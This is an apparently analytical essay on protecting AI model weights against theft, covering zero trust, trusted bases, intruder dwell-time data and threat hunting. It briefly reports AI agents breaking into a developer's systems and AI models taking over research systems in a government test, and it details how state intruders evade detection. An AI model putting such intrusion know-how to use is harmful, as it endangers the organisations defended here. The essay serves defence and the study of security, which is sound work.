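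Software makers are already fixing very large numbers of flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project behind Linux, the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Horne credited AI with speeding up both the finding and the fixing. As of early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. The number of patches doesn't show how many break-ins were prevented, because it's unclear how many of the flaws attackers would have found.

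If the maker fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it, attackers can't use it against customers who install the patch. But a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so the benefit goes to companies that install patches quickly, and there are now far more to install. The NCSC had already warned of this increase in *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026). After the Zero Energy results, it told organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

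Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders. Chismon thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely. His view seems right for day-to-day defence, where a faulty automated response may shut down the company's own systems, while an attacker loses little from a failed attempt. It's less obviously right for software makers, who can test a fix before they release it.

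### What a developer can block

Four early controls come up repeatedly in advice to companies. Each is good against particular routes and has known gaps.

Allowlisting works against malicious attachments, fake updates and most programs that an employee downloads from a compromised website. Mandiant recommends a central store of approved tools, partly because any other tool then stands out. Allowlisting does less against intruders who use software already on the machine, and Mandiant finds that both criminals and spies still do this. It also can't stop attackers from exploiting a flaw in an approved program.

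Hardware login keys are small devices that an employee plugs in or taps to log in. The key holds a secret that never leaves it and responds only to the genuine website, so the employee can't type the secret into a fake page or read it out to a caller. This makes stolen passwords nearly useless and blocks much voice phishing. It also avoids the weakness of the SecurID tokens that Lockheed Martin used in 2011, which depended on secrets that RSA also kept. Attackers can still get around hardware keys, mainly by persuading a help desk to reset an employee's login method or by stealing the digital pass that a browser keeps after a successful login. A company therefore has to ensure that its help desk checks callers' identities strictly and that those passes expire quickly.

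Once a patch exists, installing it closes the exploit route. Until then, the company has to rely on isolating vulnerable servers from the internet and from each other.

Signing code changes protects the company's own software by proving who approved each change, and servers can refuse to run anything without a valid signature. An intruder can still get into a programmer's laptop, but will find it harder to use that laptop to put malicious code on the servers. Signature checks also block supplier software that somebody has altered on its way to the company. If intruders get into the supplier's production process, though, the signature will be genuine, as it was on the SolarWinds updates.

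Email phishing, voice phishing, web compromise and stolen credentials made up 34% of the cases in Mandiant's figures. If allowlisting and hardware keys had worked perfectly at every victim, and no attacker had tried another route, they would have prevented roughly a third of the break-ins. Exploits account for nearly another third, and patching prevents only some of those.

The four controls do little to stop insiders. Most of the insiders Mandiant identified in 2025 were North Korean IT workers who had gotten jobs under false identities, so their employers had given them laptops and logins. Suppliers are a similar problem, because a developer can't impose its controls on every company whose software it uses. In 2026, the security startup Cathedral's AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software.

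### Ordinary criminals

A company that does basic security well can still prevent most intrusions by ordinary criminals. Criminals looking for money can usually choose between many victims, so they have little reason to persist with a difficult one. The NCSC's finding that AI-assisted attackers still exploit familiar weaknesses supports this, as does the decline of email phishing. The agency said in November 2026 that AI has reduced the margin for error, but that established practices still work.

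This may not last. AISI measures AI models by the length of the security tasks they can complete, measured in the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months, at an 80% success rate. Newer models then beat the projection. Criminals can't easily use the best models without safeguards, but anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. In 2025 such models were six to ten months behind the best private ones on AISI's tests, and AISI has since found a smaller gap. AISI said it could not predict from its results whether this will hold for the newest models, but if the gap is at most ten months, criminals will have a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra by autumn 2027. They could then run attacks like the one on Zero Energy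 for a few hundred dollars each, and a hardened network without round-the-clock monitoring would no longer be enough.

### The most capable states

A state that wants a particular developer's weights can't settle for an easier victim, except perhaps another leading developer. It can keep trying for years, using unpublished flaws, recruited employees and compromised suppliers. Mandiant found espionage groups deliberately targeting routers and remote-access devices, which usually can't run the software companies rely on to detect intruders. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, twice their share in 2024.

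No public evidence shows that any company can keep such attackers out indefinitely. A company that has never found a state intruder may have blocked every attempt or missed one. The exploit figures, the insider cases and RAND's advice to assume a breach all suggest that a developer should expect some attempts to succeed.

Early controls still have some value. They can force a state to use an unpublished flaw or an insider where a forged email would once have been enough. Both are scarcer, and using a flaw risks losing it, because a defender who discovers it can have it patched everywhere. AI is likely to make unpublished flaws easier to find, both for states and for the companies trying to fix them first. Until it's clear who benefits more, a developer can count on entry controls to reduce the number of intruders, but has no good reason to assume they will keep everyone out.

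## What "assume breach" commits a defender to

A company that can't keep everyone out has to plan for intruders it hasn't noticed. Security specialists call this "assume breach". People often cite the phrase as a reason to move money from entry controls to the last steps of a theft. Whether it is a good reason depends on what they mean, because the phrase covers at least four claims:

- A belief: an undetected intruder is likely enough to plan for.
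- A design rule: no protection may rely on a request coming from inside the company's network.
- An operating rule: staff should hunt for intruders, replace passwords and keys regularly, and rehearse recovery.
- A fatalist reading: no company can stop entry, so none should pay to try.

### Believing in intruders without giving up on entry

A company can assume breach while thinking that it probably has no intruder at the moment. When the loss would be severe, even a modest chance of an intruder justifies planning for one, and figures on how long intruders go unnoticed help to estimate that chance. The two rules follow fairly directly, because if an intruder may be inside, a request's origin is poor evidence of who sent it, and somebody should be looking for the intruder.

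The fatalist reading also assumes that spending money on entry controls does little to reduce theft. Expecting a breach doesn't establish this, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company faces 20 independent intrusion attempts a year, and each intruder who gets in has a 4% chance of taking the weights.

| | Weaker entry controls | Better entry controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each attempt gets in | 20% | 10% |
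| Chance of at least one intruder in the year | 99% | 88% |
| Chance that at least one takes the weights | 15% | 8% |

The company would be right to assume a breach in either case, but the better entry controls nearly halve its chance of losing the weights.

A defender can still be right that a particular control is futile. An email filter may make no difference to a state that recruits employees, and the company might achieve more by spending the same money on the key system. But the defender needs evidence about the control and the attacker to conclude this, and the assumption of a breach can't provide it.

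### Plunkett, Kindervag and BeyondCorp

On 16 December 2010, according to eWeek, Debora Plunkett of the US National Security Agency (NSA) told a security forum: "We have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in." Plunkett ran the directorate that protects national security networks. Fox News reported that Plunkett also expected the most sophisticated adversaries to go unnoticed, and described audits and sensors that the agency was using or developing to find them. The speech therefore contained the belief and both rules, but did not suggest that the NSA would stop trying to keep intruders out. A day later, Rash (2010) commented in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step* that the idea was hardly new, and that good layered security already assumed some breaches while still aiming to minimise them.

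Three months before the speech, Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, had set out the design rule under the name zero trust in *No More Chewy Centers* (2010). The title refers to an old industry saying that a network should be like an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft centre. Attackers who get through the shell of such a network can reach everything inside.

Kindervag's main examples were insiders. One of them, Philip Cummings, worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus, and sold access to credit reports to a criminal group. He left the job in 2000, but had set up a laptop that let the group keep downloading reports until 2002. The bureaus never noticed the scheme, which one of their customers, Ford's credit company, discovered from its bills and from complaints. Stronger outer defenses would not have stopped Cummings, because the company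 had hired him and given him the passwords.

Kindervag asked for secure access to every resource wherever the request comes from, the minimum access each user needs, and inspection of all traffic, internal as well as external. Security should apply "throughout the network, not just at the perimeter". The underlying idea was older. NIST, the US standards institute, traces it to a Defense Department project called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, a group that in 2004 publicised the limits of basing trust on network location.

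Google built the best-known early system of this kind, BeyondCorp. In January 2010, Google disclosed an attack from China that had stolen some of its intellectual property. *9 Years After* (Ellis, 2019) recounts that the same attackers had targeted at least 20 organisations. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora, and Google began BeyondCorp because of it, according to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a website about Google's design.

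Google's staff have given several reasons for adopting BeyondCorp. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) mentions employees who worked from cafés and phones, contractors who needed only a few systems, and infected laptops that people kept bringing inside the perimeter, but not Aurora. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) gives the security argument most plainly: once attackers get past a company's firewall, they have fairly easy access to its internal network. Google therefore moved its internal applications onto the public internet and gave access according to the user and the device. Every request needs authentication, authorisation and encryption, even if it comes from a Google office. Google still had entry controls, but each application now had its own.

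### The wording of the official guidance

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which provides the reference definition, tells designers to assume "that an attacker is present in the environment" and to trust the company's own network no more than any other. Machines "should always act as if an attacker is present on the enterprise network", for example by encrypting all their traffic. These are design instructions, and NIST gives no probability that an attacker is present.

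NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) states the belief more strongly, assuming that a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred". Under its "assume breach" principle, defenders should work "with the assumption that an adversary already has presence within the environment". That means they should deny requests by default, monitor changes and traffic continuously, and be ready to assess damage and recover quickly.

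NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) keeps the wording of the principle almost unchanged. It also says that a zero trust mindset "augments traditional perimeter-based security models", which is hard to reconcile with the fatalist reading. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, takes a similar position. Its *Foundational Security Practices* describes network controls as still important, provided that companies combine them with checks on users and devices. It also applies the operating rule by recommending compromise assessments, in which independent reviewers look for evidence that somebody has already broken in.

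Recovery helps less with model weights than with most of the assets these documents cover. A company can rebuild a damaged server or cancel a stolen password, but it can't take back a stolen copy of the weights. Threat hunters therefore have to find the intruder before the weights leave the network.

### Where zero trust puts its checks

Rose and colleagues divide access checks among three components. A policy engine decides whether to grant a request, a policy administrator opens or closes the connection accordingly, and an enforcement point stands between the requester and the resource. They compare the area behind an enforcement point to an airport's boarding area, where everyone who has passed security moves freely. An impostor can reach less when that area is smaller, so zero trust moves the checks as close as possible to each resource.

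The NSA advises defenders to "architect from the inside out", which means protecting the most critical assets first and then securing every path to them. A defender who follows this advice starts with last-step protection of the weights, but the finished system has a check at every step.

In the formula for a successful theft, zero trust mostly reduces *m*, the chance of getting near the weights unnoticed, but also *e*, the chance of a foothold. In one of the NSA's examples, an attacker steals an employee's login and tries it from an unknown device. On a traditional network the login alone is often enough, but a zero trust system refuses the device and records the attempt. In another example, a supplier's genuine update contains malicious code, as in the SolarWinds attack. The update installs, but a rule that blocks all unapproved connections probably stops the code from contacting the attacker's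 control server.

Zero trust does less to reduce *l*, the chance that the attacker then takes the weights. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a human resources employee's login and laptop may still be able to read the employee database. An attacker with the login and laptop of an engineer who is allowed to read the weights could likewise read them. Once the system grants access, other controls have to stop the attacker from decrypting or removing the weights.

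Beyond Zero, Google's successor to BeyondCorp, is meant to narrow this gap by judging each action separately. Valente and Zalewski (2026), in *Beyond Zero*, give the example of an AI agent that has permission to read sales reports and requests a confidential strategy document. BeyondCorp allows the request because the agent, the user and the machine are all valid. Beyond Zero also takes into account that the user works only on regional accounts and has recently been trying to open unrelated files. A developer could use the same approach to distinguish an engineer who runs a model from one who suddenly tries to copy it. Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *Going Beyond Zero*, report that early versions have improved Google's detection of abuse and its protection of intellectual property, but they give no figures.

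### The regress problem

Plunkett also told the 2010 forum to "assume that all the components of our system are not safe". Taken literally, this makes defence impossible, because something has to check each request, and the checker is a component too. If an intruder controls the checker, defenders can't rely on it to refuse requests. A second checker that monitors the first would have the same problem, as would any checker added after that.

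Every working design therefore exempts some components from the assumption. These form its trusted base, which must stay uncompromised for a given protection to hold. In practice, assuming a breach means assuming that intruders may control anything outside that base. Two companies can both claim to assume a breach while exempting very different things, so customers and regulators learn little from the claim until the company names its trusted base.

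In NIST's design, the base includes the policy engine and the policy administrator. Rose and colleagues warn that a compromised administrator could grant access that the rules forbid. They recommend careful configuration, monitoring and a log of every change, so the defender has to trust the log as well. The base also includes the information used to make each decision. Google had to clean up its records of employees and devices before relying on them. Tishbi and colleagues explain that bad data leads to wrong decisions and can even make a system more vulnerable.

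Beyond Zero may again add to what a defender must trust. It combines fixed rules with an AI system that can demand extra proof or block a suspicious action. As long as the AI can only add restrictions, an attacker who fools it still faces the fixed rules. But Valente and Zalewski also envisage letting it skip security-key checks when it judges the risk to be low, which would make those checks only as reliable as the AI's judgment.

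Nobody can remove the trusted base, but designers can make it smaller or divide it so that one compromise isn't enough. The main protections for model weights depend on different things:

| Protection | What must stay uncompromised |
|---|---|
| Login and access checks | The policy engine and administrator, and the records they use |
| Decryption only inside an approved accelerator | The accelerator, the process that made it, and the keys that sign its software |
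| Approval by two people | At least one of the two, and the system that verifies their approvals |
| Physical cap on outbound data | The device that enforces the cap, and every other exit |

Four cases show how much these differences matter.

### A stolen laptop

Suppose a thief steals an engineer's laptop, which holds no weights. Under the design rule, plugging it into the office network gains the thief nothing, and the thief still needs the engineer's login. A thief with both the laptop and the login can pass the checks on device and user, like the attacker in NIST's human resources example.

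The weights are then safe only if the engineer could not have taken them alone. When a request to read them needs a colleague's approval, the thief has to deceive or recruit that colleague. An unusual request may also raise an alarm. An engineer who notices the laptop is missing will report it, and the company can then cancel its access.

Malicious code on a laptop that the engineer still uses is more dangerous, because nobody reports a theft and the engineer may touch the security key whenever prompted. Two-person approval helps too, as long as the approver sees the actual request rather than what the infected laptop displays.

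### A captured login system

An intruder who controls the login system can pose as any employee, so every protection that relies on that system to verify identity fails at once. This includes two-person approval if the approvals are only entries in that system, because the intruder can enter both.

This violates the assumption that an attacker has to defeat the later controls one by one. With the earlier values of *m* = 0.4 and *l* = 0.1, an intruder with a foothold has a 4% chance of taking the weights. If the intruder also has a 5% chance of capturing a login system that all the later controls depend on, the chance of theft more than doubles, to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04, or almost 9%. Adding more controls that depend on the same login system cannot bring that chance below 5%.

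Controls that don't depend on the login system keep working if an intruder captures it. A key server can verify each approver's signature itself, using a list that the login system can't change. The accelerator can still reject unsigned software if the company keeps the signing keys elsewhere. A physical cap on outbound data also keeps working. Thiergart and colleagues would disconnect the whole network that handles the weights from outside networks, so an intruder who captured the office login system would have no direct route in. But the isolated network would still need a login system for its own users, and an insider might attack that one.

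### A compromised cloud operator

Many developers run models on rented machines. Under NIST's design, a company trusts neither its own network nor a rented one. But a cloud operator's staff, or intruders who have taken over its systems, may also control the computer that hosts the accelerator and the software that enforces the access rules. NIST suggests that a company can host its policy engine in the cloud to keep it available, but the company must then trust the operator for every access decision.

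Encryption with keys the operator doesn't hold still protects the weights when combined with accelerators that block the host machine from reading their memory. Thiergart and colleagues require protection that holds even when an attacker controls the host, but they find that current commercial chips don't meet this requirement. On Nvidia's Blackwell, the isolation depends on a protected area of the host's main processor, so that processor must also be trusted. The manufacturers' threat models also exclude physical attacks, which a cloud operator could carry out because it has the machines in its own building.

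A cap on outbound traffic helps only if the operator can't lift it, so a limit set in the operator's own network software would offer little protection. A physical device under the developer's control would offer more. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues also requires secure buildings and two vetted people for unescorted access to the areas that hold the hardware. Today's chips can't replace such precautions against a hostile operator with free access to the hardware.

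### Two colluding custodians

Two-person approval assumes that at most one of the two is dishonest. Two custodians of the weights who conspire already have valid logins and approved devices, and reading the weights is part of their jobs. Nothing in NIST's architecture forbids their requests, though an unusual pattern might reveal them.

The number of possible conspiracies grows quickly with the number of custodians. Ten people form 45 pairs and 40 people form 780, which helps explain why some of RAND's experts wanted strict limits on access. Requiring three approvals makes a conspiracy harder to organise but slows honest work.

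The remaining protections are those the two custodians can't switch off together. The enclave should run only software that other people have tested and signed, and a different team should control the outbound cap. The cap has one obvious gap, because the draft by Thiergart and colleagues sends transfers above the limit on encrypted physical drives, and two custodians might arrange such a transfer. They can't use the drive without its key, so someone else has to hold the key and confirm the destination. The draft also includes deep vetting, intensive monitoring and restrictions on custodians who leave, but acknowledges that private companies may need the government's help to vet people well enough.

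### Cost, friction, slogans and neglected basics

Zero trust takes a lot of work. The US defence department's strategy lists 152 separate activities, and the NSA's guidelines so far cover the 91 that make up its target level. Google took several years to get the basics in place. Forrester responds to such complaints in *A Look Back At Zero Trust* by arguing that the approach saves organisations trouble in the long run, but it created the concept and has promoted it for more than a decade. A better response for an AI developer is that it can start with the few systems that can read the weights, as the NSA's advice to work from the inside out implies, before converting the rest of the company. That takes less work at first, but other secrets have to wait for the same protection.

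How much the approach inconveniences staff depends on its design. BeyondCorp spared employees from having to connect through a virtual private network when they worked outside the office. Beyond Zero may add inconveniences, such as written justifications, a manager's approval or a selfie to prove who is at the keyboard. Valente conceded that authorising every action at scale "seemed like overkill at first", but argued that the growth to hundreds of thousands of workers and millions of AI agents had made it necessary (InfoQ, 2026). Google's systems have to authorise tens of millions of automated actions per second, so people can review only a tiny fraction of them. The NSA also warns that administrators may tire of denying everything by default and always assuming a breach. If they begin to approve requests without reading them, the company still has to run the checks but loses most of their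 benefit.

Critics also complain that vendors have turned the idea into a slogan. Okta's *The Definition Of Modern Zero Trust* says that marketing hype "has co-opted the term", although Okta sells login systems. Tripwire, another vendor, makes the same complaint about "assume breach" and recommends NIST's definition as a neutral alternative. The complaint about the label is fair, but a buyer can still judge a product by asking which attacks it stops after an intruder has taken over the login system, and what it has to trust.

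The objection about basic hygiene is more serious, because a company may neglect patches and old accounts while it rebuilds its access system. But NIST makes monitoring and patching part of zero trust and warns that the architecture needs sound general security to be effective. The Frontier Model Forum also lists patching alongside its newer measures. In one respect, patching matters even more under zero trust, because the enforcement points are software and an unpatched flaw in one would let an intruder attack the trusted base directly.

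## What long dwell times do and do not prove

State-backed intruders often spend months in a company's network before anyone notices them. People who favour last-step protection treat this as evidence that early detection fails. Most of that evidence is data on dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and its detection.

### The published figures

The median dwell time in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) was 14 days for 2025, up from 11 for 2024. Kutscher gives a longer series, which starts at 416 days in 2011 and reaches its lowest point, 10 days, in 2023. The 2025 figures vary greatly with the kind of intruder and with who raised the alarm:

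| Intrusions | Dwell time |
|---|---|
| All | Median 14 days |
| Found by the organisation itself | Median 9 days |
| Reported by an outsider, such as the police | Median 25 days |
| Ransomware | Median 9 days |
| Espionage | Median 122 days |
| North Korean IT workers | Median 122 days |
| BRICKSTORM, a backdoor linked to Chinese spies | Average 393 days |

The BRICKSTORM figure of 393 days is an average, which a few very long intrusions can pull well above the median. If the chance of detection were the same every day, the median would be about 272 days, still more than twice the median for espionage as a whole.

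For the North Korean IT workers, dwell time is roughly how long they worked before the employer found out who they were. In several cases, that was more than a year.

Organisations detected 52% of the 2025 intrusions themselves, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders reported 34%, and the attackers revealed the remaining 14%, typically with a ransom note. The trend in dwell time for cases that outsiders reported is unclear, because Mandiant has published two medians for 2024. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gave 26 days, but the next year's full report gave 11.

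### Spies who stayed for years

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) documents a group that had broken into at least 141 organisations since 2006, and identifies it as a unit of the Chinese army. The group kept its access for 356 days on average, and in one case for at least 1,764 days, or four years and ten months. In the vast majority of cases it kept stealing data for as long as it had access.

The largest theft Mandiant saw from a single victim was 6.5 terabytes of compressed data over ten months. The weights of a leading model also run to terabytes, so spies have already stolen a comparable amount of data from one company. But we can't infer from the ten months how long stealing weights would take, because this group kept returning for many kinds of documents.

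*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a stealthier campaign against American law firms, technology companies and software providers. The intruders put their backdoor on devices such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, which can't run the usual software for detecting intruders. They then used valid passwords, probably captured on those devices, to move to other systems. In at least two cases they reached the system that manages a company's virtual servers and copied servers that held passwords. They never switched the copies on, so the security software on them never ran.

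Kutscher reports four campaigns, including BRICKSTORM, in which intruders stayed in some networks for several years. A Chinese group whose activity generally matches what other researchers call Salt Typhoon ran a second. This group, probably active since 2020, breaks into telecommunications companies' routers and gateways and collects logins with the devices' own tools for recording traffic. In another campaign, the intruders deleted login records and ran their programs only in memory, on machines that rarely restarted.

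These cases show that capable states can hide for a very long time, but not how often they succeed, because people rarely publish reports about intruders who were caught within days and never identified.

### What the numbers leave out

An intrusion enters the statistics only when somebody detects it and calls in investigators. The 2025 figures therefore leave out intrusions that began that year and are still running, and no year's figures include those that are never found. The average dwell time for APT1 covers 91 of the 141 victims. For the other 50, either the group was still active or Mandiant did not know when it had last been there. Leaving out intrusions that are still running tends to make the average too short.

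Some very short intrusions are also missing from dwell-time data, because investigators may never learn of a thief who gets in, copies one file, deletes the tools and leaves. The BRICKSTORM investigators nearly missed some intrusions this way. Yoder and colleagues report that in several cases the backdoor was already gone from the machine, and investigators found it only in old backups.

The starting date is often a guess as well. Investigators count from the earliest evidence of malicious activity they can find, and evidence disappears over time. Mandiant warned in 2013 that many of its entry dates for APT1 were too late for this reason, which makes the intrusions look shorter than they were.

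Ransomware also shortens the overall median, because the attackers announced themselves in 44% of ransomware cases in 2025. But the effect is small, since ransomware made up only 13% of all investigations. Kutscher reports that 40.5% of the other intrusions were discovered within a week and another 18.7% within 30 days, so the median without ransomware would still be between 8 and 30 days.

Overall dwell time depends on the mix of cases. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to long-running espionage and North Korean IT workers, so the increase doesn't show that defenders have become slower at catching the same intruders. A developer that worries about states should also pay little attention to the 14-day figure, because most of the cases behind it involve other kinds of intruder.

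### The chance of lasting another day

A simple model helps to turn the median into something a defender can use. Suppose a spy has the same chance, *p*, of being detected on each day. Half of the spies last 122 days, so

(1 − *p*)¹²² = 0.5,

which gives a *p* of about 0.57% a day. The chance of lasting 30 days is then 0.9943³⁰, or about 84%, and the chance of lasting 200 days is about 32%.

The real chance is certainly not constant across all intruders. Kutscher reports how many of the 2025 intrusions came to light in each period, and from these shares one can work out the approximate daily chance of detection for the intruders who were still hidden:

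| Time since entry | Share of all cases detected | Daily chance for those still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 41.5% | 7% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20.1% | 1.8% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 26.7% | 0.8% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| 1 to 5 years | 5.8% | 0.2% |

The remaining 0.2% of cases lasted five years or more. The daily chance of detection falls by a factor of more than 30, but this doesn't mean that any particular intruder gets safer with time. Clumsy intruders and noisy criminals, whom defenders are fairly good at catching quickly, drop out in the first weeks. The more careful intruders remain, and defenders are poor at catching them at all.

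The real daily chance of catching a state that wants model weights could be lower than 0.57%, because the median covers only the spies someone eventually found. If there were one never-detected espionage case for every case in the data, defenders would have caught only a quarter of all the spies by day 122, and the average daily chance up to then would be about 0.24%.

It could also be higher. An intruder's risk of being caught depends more on what they do than on how long they have been there. A spy who requests access to the weights and starts copying them gives the defender much more to notice than one who leaves a backdoor unused for a month. A developer can also watch the few systems near its weights much more closely than an ordinary company watches its whole network. So 0.57% is a reasonable starting point for a company with typical monitoring, and a developer that has invested in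 detection should be able to do better. It can only learn how much better by testing, for instance by hiring a team to play the intruder and timing how long they go undetected.

### Ninety days of logs

Early disruption depends on learning from records of how each intruder got in, but Kutscher finds that many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days to save money. If one of them discovers an intrusion after 393 days, its logs go back only to about day 303, so it has no record of the entry or of most of what the intruder did afterwards.

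Yoder and colleagues write that in many BRICKSTORM cases the intruders had been there for longer than the logs covered, so investigators could not determine how they had entered. In at least one case, the intruders entered through a flaw unknown to the manufacturer. In others, the only evidence of how they entered was a pattern that pointed to devices at the edge of the network.

Under the same constant-rate model, 60% of espionage intrusions would last longer than 90 days, so a company that keeps logs for 90 days would lose the record of the entry in most of them. With a year of logs it would lose that record in about 13% of intrusions, and with two years in fewer than 2%. Mandiant recommends keeping the administrative logs of network devices for at least a year, but a year would still be too short for the average BRICKSTORM case.

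Keeping every record is expensive, especially the detailed records from software that monitors individual machines, which companies typically hold for 7 to 30 days. Kutscher suggests copying only selected events to long-term storage, starting with logins, programs that ran, access to sensitive resources and changes in permissions. Few systems can read an AI developer's weights, so the developer could keep years of records for those systems and the accounts that reach them at a modest cost, even if it kept much less for the rest of the company.

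The logs also have to be somewhere the intruder can't reach. Some intruders in these campaigns wiped the records on the machines they had entered, so a company should send its logs to a central store as they are written. The store should raise an alarm when a machine stops sending logs, because an intruder may have stopped them.

Even with better logs, defenders won't learn as much from an intrusion as Hutchins and colleagues had in mind. *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013) announced the release of 3,000 indicators to help others find the group. Yoder and colleagues also published indicators for BRICKSTORM, but warned that searching for exact matches was unlikely to find anything, because they had never seen the intruders use the same malware sample or control domain against two victims. A victim that knows how these intruders got in can close that route, but can't expect to recognise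 them by their tools next time.

### Whether long stays favour the last steps

The argument from dwell time is roughly that state attackers stay hidden for months, so early detection fails against them, and a developer should therefore spend its next dollar on guarding the weights.

The first step is largely right. In every one of these cases, the intruder got past the controls meant to block entry and those meant to raise an alarm in the first days. A developer would be unwise to assume that it will do much better against the same groups. But the figures cover only successful entries, so they don't measure how many attempts early controls stopped. A company that stopped 95 of a state's 100 attempts early would still have an average dwell time of a year if the other five intrusions lasted a year each.

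The second step is weaker, because the late defences failed in these cases too. APT1 took data out of its victims' networks for months or years, and Mandiant noted that the victims' existing monitoring rarely recorded or identified the theft. The BRICKSTORM intruders logged in to companies' internal code stores with valid passwords and downloaded whole collections of source code. When intruders stay for a long time and steal data, every layer has failed, so the long stay can't by itself show which layer deserves the money.

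Advocates of last-step protection can fairly reply that these victims had few real last-step controls. Their secrets were spread over mailboxes and file servers that many employees had to use, whereas a developer can put its weights behind a handful of systems with approvals, encryption and a cap on outbound data. This is a good argument, but the dwell times add little to it because it depends on how weights differ from other secrets and how well those controls work.

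Long dwell times somewhat strengthen the case for a third option, detecting intruders after they get in but before they steal the weights. If an intruder stays for 122 days, the defender has that long to find them.

### Hunting for someone who is already inside

Ordinary monitoring waits for an alarm. In threat hunting, analysts assume that an intruder has avoided the alarms and go looking for traces. The BRICKSTORM intruders avoided nearly everything that sets off an alarm, but they still had to do things that are rare in normal work. Yoder and colleagues give a list of places to look, which includes these:

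- An appliance that contacts an internet address its manufacturer doesn't control. Most appliances only need to fetch updates and send crash reports.
- An appliance that logs in to an employee's computer or a server, which it should rarely have any reason to do.
- A copy of a server that holds passwords, particularly if somebody deletes it soon afterwards.
- A new administrator account that exists for only a few minutes.
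- The backdoor itself, in old backups. Several organisations found it there.

The first item on the list is an inventory of every appliance, because companies often forget these devices and can't hunt for intruders on machines they don't know they have.

Behavioural traces like these are most useful where legitimate activity is predictable. In a large office network, analysts have to pick out an intruder's odd login from thousands of harmless ones. In a weight enclave that has few users and runs only approved software, almost any unexpected connection is worth investigating. Hunting for intruders should therefore be more productive close to the weights than elsewhere in the company, but analysts who hunt only there will have less time to act before a theft.

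Decoy logins suit these intruders' habit of using passwords they find. In one BRICKSTORM case they used a password from a vault, and in another they used one from a script. A developer can plant false administrator logins in vaults and scripts, and a single attempt to use one is strong evidence of an intruder. A careful group may suspect a trap and leave the login alone, but it then has to distrust every password it finds, which slows it down.

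Defenders can find an intruder and still fail to remove them. The BRICKSTORM group typically kept two or more compromised appliances in reserve. After one victim began investigating, the group installed a new backdoor set to stay inactive until a date months later. Yoder and colleagues conclude that the intruders were watching the response and adapting to it. A developer that finds one backdoor should expect others and cut off access to the weights while it looks for them. Otherwise, the intruders may respond to the discovery by trying to steal the weights sooner.

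### A thief who has no reason to stay

Most of the spies in these figures, like the ones Lockheed Martin faced, wanted to keep collecting information, so their dwell times reflect how long they wanted to stay as well as how well they hid. An intruder who wants a single file can leave once they have it.

Some steps in a long intrusion can be very quick. Yoder and colleagues reproduce a log in which intruders took 28 minutes to copy a server that held a company's login data and then delete the copy. The campaign's average dwell time was more than a year.

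Criminals have less reason to linger and move faster from the start. In one 2025 case that Kutscher describes, a ransomware group was working in the network by hand about two hours after an employee visited a compromised website. It stole terabytes of data through ordinary file-synchronisation services before destroying the backups. Ransomware groups often gain administrative control within hours. In AISI's Zero Energy test, which had no defenders watching, the fastest AI model needed a median of about 15 hours to take over the research systems. At a 0.57% daily chance of detection, an intruder who needs 15 hours has well under a 1% chance of being caught.

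A state that wants weights may still have reasons to stay in the network. It might get in months before the model it wants has finished training, or need a long time to find an account that can read the weights. It may also want the next model, or research that isn't in the weights. So a developer has to plan for both a thief who stays for a year and one who leaves within days, though the dwell-time figures describe only the first.

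For the fast thief, what counts is the daily chance of detection compared with the number of days the theft takes. With a constant daily chance, the defender's chance of catching the thief in time would be:

| Daily chance of detection | Theft takes 5 days | 30 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57% | 3% | 16% | 49% |
| 2% | 10% | 45% | 91% |
| 5% | 23% | 79% | Over 99% |

To have an even chance of catching a thief who needs ten days, a developer would have to detect 6.7% of undetected intruders each day, about twelve times the rate that the espionage median implies. Monthly searches by hunting teams won't achieve that. The developer would need automatic alarms on the systems nearest the weights, and people on duty at all hours who can act on them.

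The other way to improve the odds is to make the theft take longer. Each approval the thief has to forge and each limit on outbound data adds days of activity that somebody might notice. If a team has a 2% chance of detecting the thief each day, a control that stretches the theft from 5 days to 30 raises the chance of detection from 10% to 45%, even if it never blocks anyone outright. Without monitoring, the control delays the theft but doesn't make detection more likely.

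## Guarding the weights and their decryption keys

An intruder who gets close to the weights still needs either both the encrypted file and its key, or access to a machine that has already decrypted the weights. A developer can't eliminate the risk from such machines, because a chip has to work with the decrypted weights to produce an answer. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes them as too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need.

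That paper is the most detailed public design for keeping weights secret while a model runs. Pattern Labs, a security company, is now called Irregular. The paper sets out principles and risks but doesn't claim that Anthropic's systems already work this way.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

Encryption protects only the copies that a company encrypts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a model normally finishes training outside protected hardware, so a readable copy exists before the encrypted one. They advise destroying the readable copy once the encrypted one is ready, or training inside protected hardware as well.

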